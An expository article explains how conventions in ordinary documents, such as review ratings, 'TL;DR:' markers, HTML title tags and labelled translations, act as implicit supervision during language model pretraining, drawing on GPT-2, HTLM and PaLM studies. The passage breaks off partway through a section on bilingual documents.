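# How document conventions act as labels in language model pretraining

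## How ordinary documents can act as labelled data

A language model is a program that estimates how a text continues. Developers make one mainly by *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which the program is trained to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text (the *corpus*), most of it from the web. Nobody marks the summaries and translations in the corpus before training, but the people who wrote the documents often did so for their readers. For example, they typed "TL;DR:" before a summary, "in French:" before a French phrase, or a score at the end of a review.

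A habit like this is a *document convention*, a recurring way of laying out or marking text so that one part identifies what another part is. In machine learning, *supervision* means training on examples that come with the right answer attached. *Implicit supervision* is the training signal from labels that writers put in documents for their readers, with no model in mind. A model may learn a good deal from these labels, or it may learn the same abilities from the rest of the text, and the finished model looks much the same either way.

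### One token in a product review

Models read text in *tokens*, usually words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its *weights* (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) so that the token which actually followed becomes more probable. The penalty at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. The penalties over a document add up to the negative logarithm of the whole document's probability, because that probability is a product:

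$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The right answer to each guess is simply the next piece of text, so no annotator has to supply it. In the words of Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, "the data provides its own labels". Most of these labels are dull. Some are not, as in this invented review:

> The kettle boils in under two minutes and the handle stays cool. I have since bought one for my mother. Rating: 5/5

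Suppose for simplicity that the model reads "5/5" as one token. For most of the review, the model is learning to predict English, and perhaps learning a little about kettles. At the last position, it has to use the whole review and the word "Rating:" to divide its probability among "1/5", "2/5" and so on. If it gives "5/5" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms); at 0.9 it is 0.11. To keep the penalty low over millions of different reviews, the model has to get good at judging from the prose how satisfied the writer was.

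That is sentiment classification, a standard labelled task, and the model's penalty is usually the same as a purpose-built classifier's. Researchers have also trained such classifiers on product reviews. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) describes a dataset drawn from 34.7 million Amazon reviews, in which one or two stars became "negative" and four or five became "positive", as well as a version that kept all five scores. The researchers moved the score into a separate column, whereas in the kettle review it stays in the text and the model processes it as one more token.

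### The shared minimum

The general form of this argument comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights trained on about 8 million web documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues start from the usual description of a task as a conditional distribution, p(output | input). A system that does many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), since the same English sentence might need to be translated or summarized.

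Text can state all of these. Radford and colleagues borrow a format from earlier work by McCann and colleagues, in which a translation example is the sequence "translate to french, english text, french text" and a reading-comprehension example is an instruction followed by a document, a question and an answer. Write such a sequence as a task *t*, an input *x* and an output *y*. The language model's penalty then splits into parts:

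$$-\log p(t,x,y)=-\log p(t)-\log p(x\mid t)-\log p(y\mid t,x)$$

Ordinary supervised training scores only the last part. Pretraining scores the sum. Averaged over the data, each part is as small as it can be when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and a sufficiently flexible model can match all of them at once. So a model with the lowest possible total also has the lowest possible value for the last part, which is to say that the global minimum of the unsupervised objective is also a global minimum of the supervised one. (The converse fails. A perfect translator might be hopeless at predicting which sentence somebody will want translated.)

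The argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited in two ways. First, a model at the minimum reproduces whatever the documents contain, so if reviewers routinely give five stars to kettles that leak, it predicts five stars for leaking kettles. Second, training may never reach the minimum. In preliminary experiments with the artificial format, Radford and colleagues found that large enough language models did learn several tasks, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision. One likely reason is that little of the training signal comes from the label; in the kettle review, the score is only about one token in twenty-five. GPT-2 had not reached the minimum either, as even its largest version still underfitted its training text.

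*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appear in a fairly consistent order during pretraining, across models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters and even across different training data. A model may therefore lack a skill only because its training stopped too early. The order alone doesn't show which documents a model learned a skill from.

Real web pages seldom contain a task, an input and an output in sequence, and Radford and colleagues concede that it is a large step from their tidy setup to "language in the wild". They speculate that a model with enough capacity will start to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in natural text, because doing so improves its predictions. They tested GPT-2 on a range of tasks without changing its weights or design after pretraining, a setting they call *zero-shot*. The term has since narrowed to mean a test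 with no worked examples in the prompt (the text that a user gives a trained model to continue). On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about documents, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, and GPT-2 had used none of the roughly 127,000 training examples. Its results on summarization and translation were weaker.

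OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), attributes GPT-2's abilities to the "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks" in a diverse corpus. This is a reasonable guess. The CoQA score is evidence that GPT-2 could answer questions, but it does not show whether that ability came from interviews and FAQ pages or from general practice at following a text.

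### The mapping, the cue, and patterns with no label

A document convention can act as a label in two different ways. It may supply the *mapping* from inputs to outputs, such as which score goes with which prose or which French word translates an English one. It may also supply a *cue*, a marker of which task or kind of text comes next. In the kettle review, the pairing of the prose with "5/5" supplies the mapping, and "Rating:" is the cue.

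A document convention can prompt a model to do a task without teaching it much about the task. Suppose a model has already learned, from review prose alone, a good internal measure of how pleased a writer is. A few lines ending in "Rating:" might be enough for it to start outputting that measure as a score. The convention would have supplied the cue and a scale, but almost none of the knowledge. A page with an English paragraph beside its French version, by contrast, could teach a model a good deal about translating between the two languages without any cue.

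The imagined model learned to measure satisfaction by *bottom-up pattern learning*, which means learning a structure from regularities in the text when no part of the text names that structure. The simplest regularity is *co-occurrence*, how often two words appear near each other in a corpus. If "sturdy" often appears near "recommend" and "flimsy" near "refund", a program that only counts neighbouring words can begin to separate approving words from disapproving ones. Linguists knew this principle by the 1950s, when J. R. Firth remarked that you know a word by the company it keeps.

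The idea that documents come with useful supervision also predates GPT-2, under other names. Roth (2017), in *Incidental Supervision*, argued that researchers could never annotate enough data for every task and should use weak signals already in the data for reasons unrelated to the task. In his clearest example, Wikipedia editors link a mention of "Clinton" to the right article for readers' convenience, and a program can learn from many such links to tell Hillary Clinton from Bill Clinton or the Clinton nuclear plant. Another example has no labels. The name "Hussein" becomes more and less common in English and Russian news at the same times, which gives a hint about how to write it in Russian, though a weak one because "Iraq" follows a similar curve.

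Roth distinguishes incidental supervision from *distant supervision*, where a heuristic automatically labels a complete training set. With incidental signals, a complete training set may never exist, and the algorithm has to combine several hints. He also says the same assumptions underlie word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words according to the contexts they appear in. So "incidental supervision" is the broader term, covering author-supplied labels like the Wikipedia links as well as much bottom-up learning.

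In *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, Mingda Chen (2022) uses the term "natural supervision" for training on structure that documents already contain. Chen argues that pretraining on plain text often removes this structure, and restores some of it by training models on Wikipedia's hyperlinks, section titles and category graph. For example, a link from the word "France" to the article on the national football team shows that the sentence is about the team rather than the country. Chen defines self-supervised learning, of which next-token prediction is the main kind, as learning from plain text without extra information from human annotations, even naturally occurring ones. The kettle review doesn't fit neatly into this division, because its score is a human annotation but is also part of the plain text used in ordinary pretraining.

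### A sentiment detector without star ratings

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a model that OpenAI trained two years before GPT-2. It was trained only on Amazon reviews, which makes it a convenient case for distinguishing labels from patterns. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that processes text piece by piece and carries a running summary forward. It learned to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million reviews. The summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units, and one of them tracked whether the review was favourable. The researchers sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy by setting a single threshold on that unit. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

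The model had probably not seen the star ratings. Radford and colleagues write that it had "only been trained on the text of product reviews", and McAuley's *Amazon product data* lists the star rating and the review text as separate fields in the source dataset. Neither source states outright that the ratings were left out of training, and some reviewers write "five stars" in their reviews. But the reviews do not seem to have systematically ended with a label like "Rating: 5/5", and the model still learned sentiment.

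Radford and colleagues say that why it did so is an open question. They suggest that sentiment is useful for prediction, since a writer who has complained for three sentences is likely to go on complaining, and a model that keeps track of this will guess the next words better. The unit also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held it at its positive extreme, the model wrote mostly favourable reviews, and at its negative extreme, mostly unfavourable ones. A later version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), adds a second trained model whose best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB, so the result was not limited to one training run.

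The researchers did use labels after training the model. They fitted a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal numbers, on sentences that people had marked as positive or negative. They used a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and noticed how few units the probe used. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that 11 labelled examples were enough to match one earlier system and 232 to match the best one, where both earlier systems had trained on 6,920. Eleven sentences are too few to teach a classifier what praise sounds like in general. The labels acted more like the cue, picking out the relevant numbers and fixing which end of the scale meant "positive". Fixing the direction matters because the unit ran the other way round in two reproductions of the model.

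The claim that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information has fared less well. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, repeated the analysis on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52% |

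A random choice of 100 units usually classified sentiment better than the famous single unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, accuracy with all the units fell to 52.17%, about chance. These results change the account of where and how robustly the model stores sentiment, but not the point about its origin, since the information was still present, spread over many units, in a model that had probably never trained on a rating field.

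### How researchers test for implicit supervision

The simplest test is to count how often the convention appears in the corpus. For the kettle review, that would mean searching for "Rating:" followed by a score. Radford and colleagues did something similar when they printed examples of French phrases alongside their English translations from GPT-2's training text. A count can show that the labels were available, but not that the model used them. If the count is very low, the model is unlikely to have learned from them. A count also misses any variants the searcher didn't think of.

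Researchers can also remove the cue from the prompt, giving the trained model the review without "Rating:" to see whether it still produces a score. They compare results with and without the cue, using accuracy for ratings. For translation, where many answers are acceptable, they often use *BLEU*, a score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation. A large drop when the cue is removed is good evidence that the cue mattered, but it is no evidence about the mapping, because even a model that had learned sentiment entirely bottom-up would not be expected to print "5/5" unprompted.

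Scrambling the labels tests whether the model learned the mapping from reviews to scores before it saw the prompt. The test usually uses a *few-shot* prompt, which contains a few worked examples, here several reviews with their scores. Doing a task from such examples, with no change to the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. If the experimenter shuffles the scores among the reviews and the model still rates a new review correctly, it must have learned the mapping in training and used the examples only as a cue. The test can't show whether the model learned that mapping from labelled documents or from bottom-up patterns.

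The most direct way to test this is *ablation* with retraining: remove or corrupt one kind of training data, train a fresh model, and measure what it fails to learn. Deleting every "Rating:" line removes both the cue and the mapping between reviews and scores, while shuffling the scores across the corpus keeps the cue but destroys the mapping. A fair comparison needs a control model trained with the same amount of other text removed. Retraining can take a lot of computation. The 2017 review model took a month to train on four graphics processors. Puri and colleagues later trained a model of the same size for three passes over the data in four hours, but they needed 128 processors. Researchers may therefore have to run ablations on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

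Readers can also infer too much from an ablation that has no effect. In the sentiment table above, deleting the unit did not hurt performance, although the unit alone was a good predictor, because other units held the same information. Training data can be redundant in the same way. Even if a model trained without the "Rating:" lines performs well, a model trained with them may still have learned from them.

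Researchers can also add a label instead of removing one. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a narrower dataset) on Amazon reviews so that it writes reviews for a given star rating and product category. This shows that a model can learn to use such labels when people attach them consistently. Conventions in ordinary documents are patchier and less reliably applied, so they may be too weak to have the same effect.

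Finally, a model's training data may never have contained the convention. The review model is roughly such a case for star ratings. Models of historical text are cleaner cases for modern conventions. One of them is TypewriterLM, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists among several date-bounded models. It has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, when "TL;DR:" and web addresses did not exist. If a model like this still has some ability, the modern label was not necessary for it. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the old corpus also lacks many other things. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the base version of TypewriterLM encodes text from before its cutoff at 1.235 bits per byte and later text at 1.604 (lower means better prediction), so it is worse at later text in general, whether or not that text contains the convention.

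## Summaries marked "TL;DR:" and titles marked in HTML

"TL;DR" is short for "too long; didn't read". Readers first used it to complain about long posts, and writers then adopted it to label short summaries of their own text. The label is common enough on Reddit that Völske and colleagues used it to build a summarization dataset in 2017, with about 4 million posts and their writers' summaries. Other researchers later gathered more than 9 million such posts written between 2005 and 2021, but selected only 1.7 million as high-quality examples.

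A post like this pairs a long text with its summary, marked "TL;DR:". By the shared-minimum argument, a model that predicted such posts perfectly would therefore also summarize them the way their writers do.

### GPT-2 with and without the marker

Radford and colleagues tested how GPT-2 responds to "TL;DR:" on a standard test set of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, each paired with a reference summary of about three sentences. They added the marker after each article and had the model generate 100 tokens. The model picked each token at random from the two most probable, which made its text less repetitive than always taking the top one. They kept the first three generated sentences as the summary. For comparison, they also ran the test without the marker.

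They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how much wording an output shares with the reference summary. If the output contains *a* items, the reference contains *b*, and *m* of them match, the score is

$$F=\frac{2m}{a+b}$$

multiplied by 100. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "Three journalists go on trial in Cairo" and the output is "Cairo court tries three journalists". Three words match, so ROUGE-1 is 50. One pair matches, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 20, and ROUGE-L is 33. The output is a good summary, but it gets no credit for "tries".

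| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised system at the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older supervised neural network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences of the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
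| GPT-2 without the marker | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

GPT-2's summaries were poor. Their average ROUGE score was barely higher than that of three random sentences from the article, and their ROUGE-2 score was lower. They looked like summaries but often focused on recent content from the article and mixed up details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

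GPT-2's performance drops by 6.4 points without the marker. The letters themselves don't suggest a summary, so GPT-2 must have learned what the marker means from pages that used or explained it. It is unclear how many such pages were in its training set. The Reddit counts don't measure this, because GPT-2 was trained on pages outside Reddit that Reddit users linked to, and Radford and colleagues don't report how often the marker appears in those pages.

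Some of the drop may occur because GPT-2, without the marker, continues the article instead of restating it, and new material shares fewer words with the reference summary. Judging by the score for three random sentences, a model that merely switched from continuing the article to repeating parts of it would also gain about six points. It would have helped to test another ending, such as "Comments:", since any heading signals that the article is over. The outputs look like summaries, which is some evidence that GPT-2 was doing more than repeating, but this resemblance is an impression and was not measured.

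Even a much better score would not have shown where GPT-2 learned to condense text. Newspapers put the main facts first and then repeat them in more detail, which is why the first three sentences do so well in the table. Abstracts, headlines and blog posts about other people's articles also pair long texts with short ones, without any "TL;DR:". GPT-2 could have learned to condense from these and needed only a modest number of marked posts to connect that ability with the marker. In that case, the marked posts taught it very little about how to condense.

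Current chat models write far better summaries than GPT-2 when a user asks for them, but their developers have trained them further to follow instructions, often with example summaries. They are therefore poor evidence of what a model learns about summarizing from web pages alone.

### A title as a label for the page below it

Few web pages contain "TL;DR:", but most have a title. Web pages are written in HTML, a language in which *tags* mark the parts of a document. The title tag encloses the short text that a browser shows on the page's tab, and the body tag encloses the page itself. *HTLM* (Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues, 2021) argued that titles can be excellent summaries of the text below them, and that discarding the tags loses useful supervision. Programmers also often label a section of a page with a "class" attribute, a name such as "headline" or "entry-content".

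The researchers, from Facebook AI and the University of Washington, trained their model on 23 terabytes of simplified HTML from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw HTML is mostly scripts and layout instructions, so they deleted menus, forms, footers and other sections with little text, and removed all HTML attributes except "class" and "id". This cut 94% of the characters from an average page. About 85% of the simplified documents then fit into 1,024 tokens, the model's maximum input length.

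HTLM doesn't predict text strictly from left to right. It is based on BART, a model whose training hides short stretches of a document and has the model restore them from everything around them. If the hidden stretch happens to be in a title, the model has to work out the title from the article, and that becomes a way to ask for summaries. A prompt looks roughly like this invented example:

```
<title> [hidden, about 12 tokens] </title>
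<body> The trial of three journalists resumed
in Cairo on Tuesday ... </body>
```

The approximate length in the brackets is a *size hint*. Ordinary BART gives the user little control over how much it writes in a gap, so the researchers trained HTLM with hints for 80% of the hidden stretches. For a stretch of *m* tokens, the hint was

$$n=\max\bigl(1,\lfloor \mathcal{N}(m,\,0.1m)\rfloor\bigr)$$

which is a random number centred on the true length, rounded down and never below one. The noise grows with the length, so the model learns to treat the hint as a rough target. With hints of 5, 8, 12 and 15, HTLM wrote longer and longer titles for a news report about a trial in Cairo. The facts changed along with the length. The three defendants were Egyptian in the first title, British in the next two and British-Egyptian in the last, while the article described one of them as Canadian-Egyptian.

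Aghajanyan and colleagues compared HTLM with PEGASUS, a plain-text model that its developers had built for summarization by hiding important sentences in news articles and training it to regenerate them. Neither model had training on the summaries in the test sets. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Test set | PEGASUS | HTLM, automatic prompt | HTLM, hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (news headlines) | 23.39 | 28.73 | 31.61 |
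| CNN and Daily Mail | 32.90 | 34.65 | 38.51 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 19.27 | 17.14 | 22.34 |
| Reddit TIFU (Reddit posts) | 14.66 | 8.15 | 15.81 |

The biggest gain, about 8 points, was on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline. This fits the idea that HTLM learned from titles, since headlines are so similar to them. The CNN and Daily Mail score is less impressive than it looks, because copying an article's first three sentences scored 40.38 in Radford and colleagues' test. The researchers also used training data for the hand-written prompts, with up to 50 examples to find each prompt and the average length of the training summaries to set the size hint. Still, length control explains only a small part of the gain, since the automatic prompts scored only 1.2 to 2.0 points lower without size hints.

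The automatic prompts are better evidence that HTLM had learned the convention itself. To make one, the researchers gave the model an article and its summary with gaps around them, and had it fill in the markup. With an article from Gigaword, HTLM put the summary inside a title tag and the article inside a section with the class "entry-content". It also added "The Washington Post" to the title, as a newspaper's website might. So HTLM could recognize which text belonged in a title as well as write one. On Reddit posts, though, the automatic prompts did much worse than PEGASUS.

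On other tasks, HTLM's advantage over plain-text models was smaller. HTLM has about 400 million weights, and it was compared with a version of GPT-3 that has 350 million. On four classification tests without training examples, HTLM won three and lost the fourth by 5 points. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it beat BART-Large on every task, but by less than 2 points each time.

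Aghajanyan and colleagues started HTLM from the trained weights of BART-Large and trained it for another 330,000 steps on the new pages. They did not train a second copy on the same pages with the tags removed, so the extra training, the different data and the markup could each have contributed to HTLM's scores.

### What a markup prompt is worth

The paper claims that markup prompts are worth "up to a thousand extra training examples". It uses a method proposed by Le Scao and Rush in 2021, which measures a prompt by the training data it saves. In the MNLI task, for example, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model can be trained for this by adding a new output layer, called a *classification head*, which has to learn the task from scratch. It can also be trained by putting the two sentences into a prompt with a gap, which the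 model learns to fill with a word such as "yes" or "no". The experimenter trains both versions on different amounts of data, finds how many examples each needs to reach the same accuracy, and takes the difference as the prompt's worth.

Aghajanyan and colleagues did this for HTLM and three plain-text models, and wrapped HTLM's prompts in an HTML element. The middle columns give the number of examples that a prompt saved:

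| Task | HTLM | Best plain-text model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6,025 | 5,010 | 1,015 |
| BoolQ | 855 | 752 | 103 |
| CB | 255 | 150 | 105 |
| RTE | 840 | 305 | 535 |
| WiC | 45 | −110 | 155 |

The paper doesn't identify the comparison behind "up to a thousand", but the MNLI result fits. MNLI is the best case of the five, and the uncertainty on HTLM's figure alone is 440 examples. On BoolQ the difference is well within the error. Most of the saving on MNLI comes from using a prompt at all. The extra thousand comes from changing the model, its training data and the wrapping together, so the figure doesn't mean that adding a tag to a prompt saves a thousand examples.

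The researchers also replaced the answer word with a random first name, which kept the prompt's pattern but removed its sensible answer. On MNLI, HTLM needed only 692 more examples to make up for this, out of a total advantage of 6,025, so most of the advantage there seems to have come from the pattern. Aghajanyan and colleagues write that the pattern accounts for the entire advantage on CB, a small dataset, but their numbers appear to support the opposite conclusion. The normal prompt saved 255 examples compared with a classification head, and also 255 compared with the nonsense version, so the pattern with a meaningless answer saved roughly none.

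### What happens to markup before training

HTLM remained an exception. Most developers first turn web pages into plain text with a program called an *extractor*, which also tries to drop menus and advertisements. They do this partly because raw pages are long. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Dripper* that raw pages averaged 44,590 tokens, compared with 6,960 after they stripped out scripts, styling and most attributes. "TL;DR:" generally survives extraction because it is ordinary text, but title tags are removed, though the words inside them may be kept.

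Whether these labels reach the model depends on choices that developers made for other reasons. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) describes several. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, which removed nearly all headings. The same rule would delete a "TL;DR:" line that lacked a final full stop. FineWeb's developers ran their extractor in its default mode, which keeps list markers but drops heading markers. Markdown is a simple notation in which, for example, a line starting with "##" is a heading. Meta removed all Markdown from the web text for Llama 3 after finding that it harmed a model trained mainly on web pages.

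A heading without its "##" is still a short line on its own, which may be enough to mark it as a heading. Freeburg tested this on five pretrained models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion weights. Deleting a heading or similar announcement made the prose after it harder for the models to predict, but changing only the announcement's notation had no measurable effect. If that holds up, C4's filter, which deletes the whole heading, matters more than FineWeb's, which deletes only the "##". The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it concerns how trained models use headings rather than what they learned from them.

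Training models on the same pages put through different extractors should give more direct evidence. Ma, Qiu and colleagues did this in *AICC* (2025), using models with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on 62 billion tokens. They extracted one corpus with Trafilatura, a popular rule-based tool, and the other with their own extractor, which uses a small language model to pick out the main content and then converts it to Markdown, keeping headings, tables and formulas intact. Both corpora went through the same filters. The model trained on Markdown averaged 50.82% across 13 benchmarks, and the model trained on Trafilatura's output averaged 49.74%.

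Ma and colleagues take this as direct evidence that extraction quality matters, and it probably does. The result is weaker evidence about markup, because their documents were 1.16 times longer on average, so the Markdown model's pages also contained text that Trafilatura had dropped. The Markdown model's lead was also not very steady. At 54.5 billion tokens, shortly before the end of training, the Trafilatura model was slightly ahead.

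*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three rule-based extractors and found almost no difference on standard language tests. At the one-billion-weight scale, repeated runs averaged 28.3 with resiliparse and 28.6 with Trafilatura, a difference well within the noise. The resulting corpora differed in more than formatting, because the extractor affects which pages pass the later filters. Of the pages that passed, 61% did so under only one of the three extractors.

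Li and colleagues collected pages with data tables, made them 20% of the training mix and tested models of 7 billion weights on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9 with text extracted by resiliparse, 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. JusText's low score is expected because it usually deletes tables. Trafilatura writes tables in Markdown, while resiliparse only puts spaces between the cells, yet resiliparse scored higher even when the test tables were in Markdown. This may be because Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells. JusText also did worst on programming, and it often drops code blocks. For both tables and code, keeping the content seems to have mattered more than marking it.

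None of these benchmarks asked a model to summarize anything, so they neither support nor weaken HTLM's claim about titles. A proper test would train one model on pages with title tags, another on the same pages with the titles as bare lines, and a third with the titles deleted. A similar test for "TL;DR:" would train one model on the original corpus, another on a copy without the marker, and a third on a copy without the marker or the summaries that follow it. The experimenter would then have to request summaries in several ways, including with worked examples, because a model that has never seen "TL;DR:" cannot be expected to respond to it. No one appears to have run these causal tests. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Aghajanyan and colleagues did, and the extractor studies did not include them.

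## Translations that appear on web pages

GPT-2's developers removed non-English web pages from its training data, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could still translate a little. On a standard test set of news sentences, it scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English and 5 from English to French.

Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt with several example pairs, each written as a sentence, an equals sign and the sentence's translation. The prompt ended with a new sentence and another equals sign, and they took the first sentence GPT-2 generated as the translation. GPT-2 scored poorly. The best system trained without translated sentences had reached 33.5 from French to English, although such systems typically learned from about 500 times as much French as GPT-2 did. From English to French, GPT-2 did slightly worse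 than a program that replaces each word using an automatically built dictionary. Radford and colleagues attribute the better score into English to GPT-2's strong command of English. Presumably a rough idea of what a French sentence means is enough to write a plausible English one.

The ten megabytes of French in GPT-2's training text may be more useful than their size suggests, because people who quote French on English pages often explain what it means. In one example, a man says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and the writer adds "I'm not a fool" in brackets. Another page gives the old patent notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", followed by "translated to English" and the English meaning. These passages pair the French with its English equivalent, and phrases like "in French" or "translated to English" mark the pair as a translation. Radford and colleagues printed only six such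 examples, which is too few to show how common they were.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched for other languages in six English corpora, including OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training set. They ran a language classifier on each line and estimated that the corpora contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. They also read 200 lines marked as non-English from each corpus. In the OpenWebText sample, 175 lines were entirely in another language and two contained a translation. This method misses translations that run over several lines, because it treats a French paragraph above its English version as one French line and one English line.

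Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested RoBERTa, an English model, on filling in hidden words and identifying parts of speech in about fifty languages. It did better in languages that appeared more in its training corpus, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. These results suggest that stray foreign text affects how well an English model handles other languages, but they don't show whether translations matter more than other foreign text.

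### Thirty million pairs in PaLM's training data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Because the data ran to 780 billion tokens, they filtered it in stages. They split it into *instances*, which were documents or pieces of documents up to 2,048 tokens long, and used a program to guess the language of each word. They counted an instance as bilingual if it had at least ten consecutive words in English and at least five in one of 44 other languages, counting characters instead of words for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. About 1.4% of instances met this test.

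Translations make up a minority of bilingual text. Briakou and colleagues read 100 English–French instances and found ordinary translations in 20, such as a mathematics abstract in both languages. In another 20, the two languages were more loosely related, such as an English essay discussing a French passage. In 24, unrelated French and English appeared on the same page. The rest were mostly French names and references, or conversations that switched between languages.

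To find translated sentences automatically, they used an *encoder*, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. This one gives similar lists to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. For each sentence in the less common language of an instance, they found the closest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if it was close enough. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of instances and more than 30 million pairs in total, from 6.6 million for French down to about 5,300 for Gujarati. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of these pairs translated French to English nearly as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset, scoring 37.3 BLEU compared with 38.1.

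Languages with more text in PaLM's data also had more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. This makes PaLM's translation scores hard to interpret. If it translates French better than Gujarati, the reason could be the millions of French translations or the much larger amount of French text.

### Labels in front of the translations

Briakou and colleagues also looked for the labels that writers put before translations. They collected common words followed by a colon, sorted them by hand, and tried each kind as a prompt for the full PaLM model. The table shows results for translation out of English with no worked examples. Quality is measured in *chrF*, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared character sequences instead of words.

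| Kind of label | Times found | chrF | Output in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English name ("French:") | 1,464 | 31.1 | 69.1% |
| Language code ("FR:") | 568 | 11.2 | 18.8% |
| Language's own name ("Français:") | 981 | 45.0 | 97.2% |
| Word for translation ("Traduction:") | 1,305 | 41.6 | 83.5% |

The counts add up to 4,318 labels, or about one for every 7,000 translation pairs. The search would have missed other formats, but most of the translations that Briakou and colleagues read followed no standard pattern. Writers usually just put the two versions on the same page. PaLM's training data therefore had far more examples of translation than of any particular label for it.

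Changing "French:" to "Français:", and likewise for the other languages, raised the average score by 14 points. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average was 50.3 with either kind of label. The choice of label made little difference for translation into English. So PaLM could translate into these languages better than the standard prompt showed, and much of its apparent weakness came from answering in the wrong language.

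It is less clear that PaLM had learned "Français:" as a label for translations. The search found no Arabic labels, yet using the Arabic name for Arabic raised that language's score from 20.0 to 50.9. A simpler explanation is that any Arabic word at the end of a prompt makes more Arabic likely. Language codes are a better test, because "DE:" doesn't look like German. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, where the codes were fairly common in the data, scores were 4 points higher with codes than with English names. For the low-resource languages, where the search found no codes, using them lowered the score from 28.3 to 2.7. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if PaLM had learned the codes from pages that used them.

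### Small PaLM models without the translations

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, after removing different parts of the data. They started with the translations, then removed the rest of the bilingual text, and finally removed everything that wasn't English. Each time, they filled the gap with text from the categories that remained, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no worked examples:

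| Training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text with translations made up only about 0.5% of the training data, but the smaller model lost more than half of its score without it. The larger model lost less than a tenth. For translation out of English, five worked examples did not rescue the smaller model, which dropped from 30.9 to 18.7 chrF, while the larger one dropped from 47.7 to 44.7. (The paper's five-example scores into English are less trustworthy, because they are identical for the "no bilingual text" and "English only" models.)

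The larger "English only" model still reached 17.3, but it could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from foreign text that their filters missed and from the similarity of these languages to English. GPT-2's training data also contained some French that remained after filtering.

### A web corpus with the bilingual pages removed

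In the most thorough test of this kind, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (January 2026), Shao, Tang and colleagues built three corpora of 120 billion tokens, each with equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. They removed every bilingual document they could find, then put back one type at a time. A similar experiment would show how much models learn from "TL;DR:".

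To find the bilingual documents, they first estimated how much of each document was in each language. They ran a classifier on every sentence and weighted its confidence scores by sentence length. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the resulting shares of English and the other language, the document's *entropy* is

$$H=-P_1\log P_1-P_2\log P_2$$

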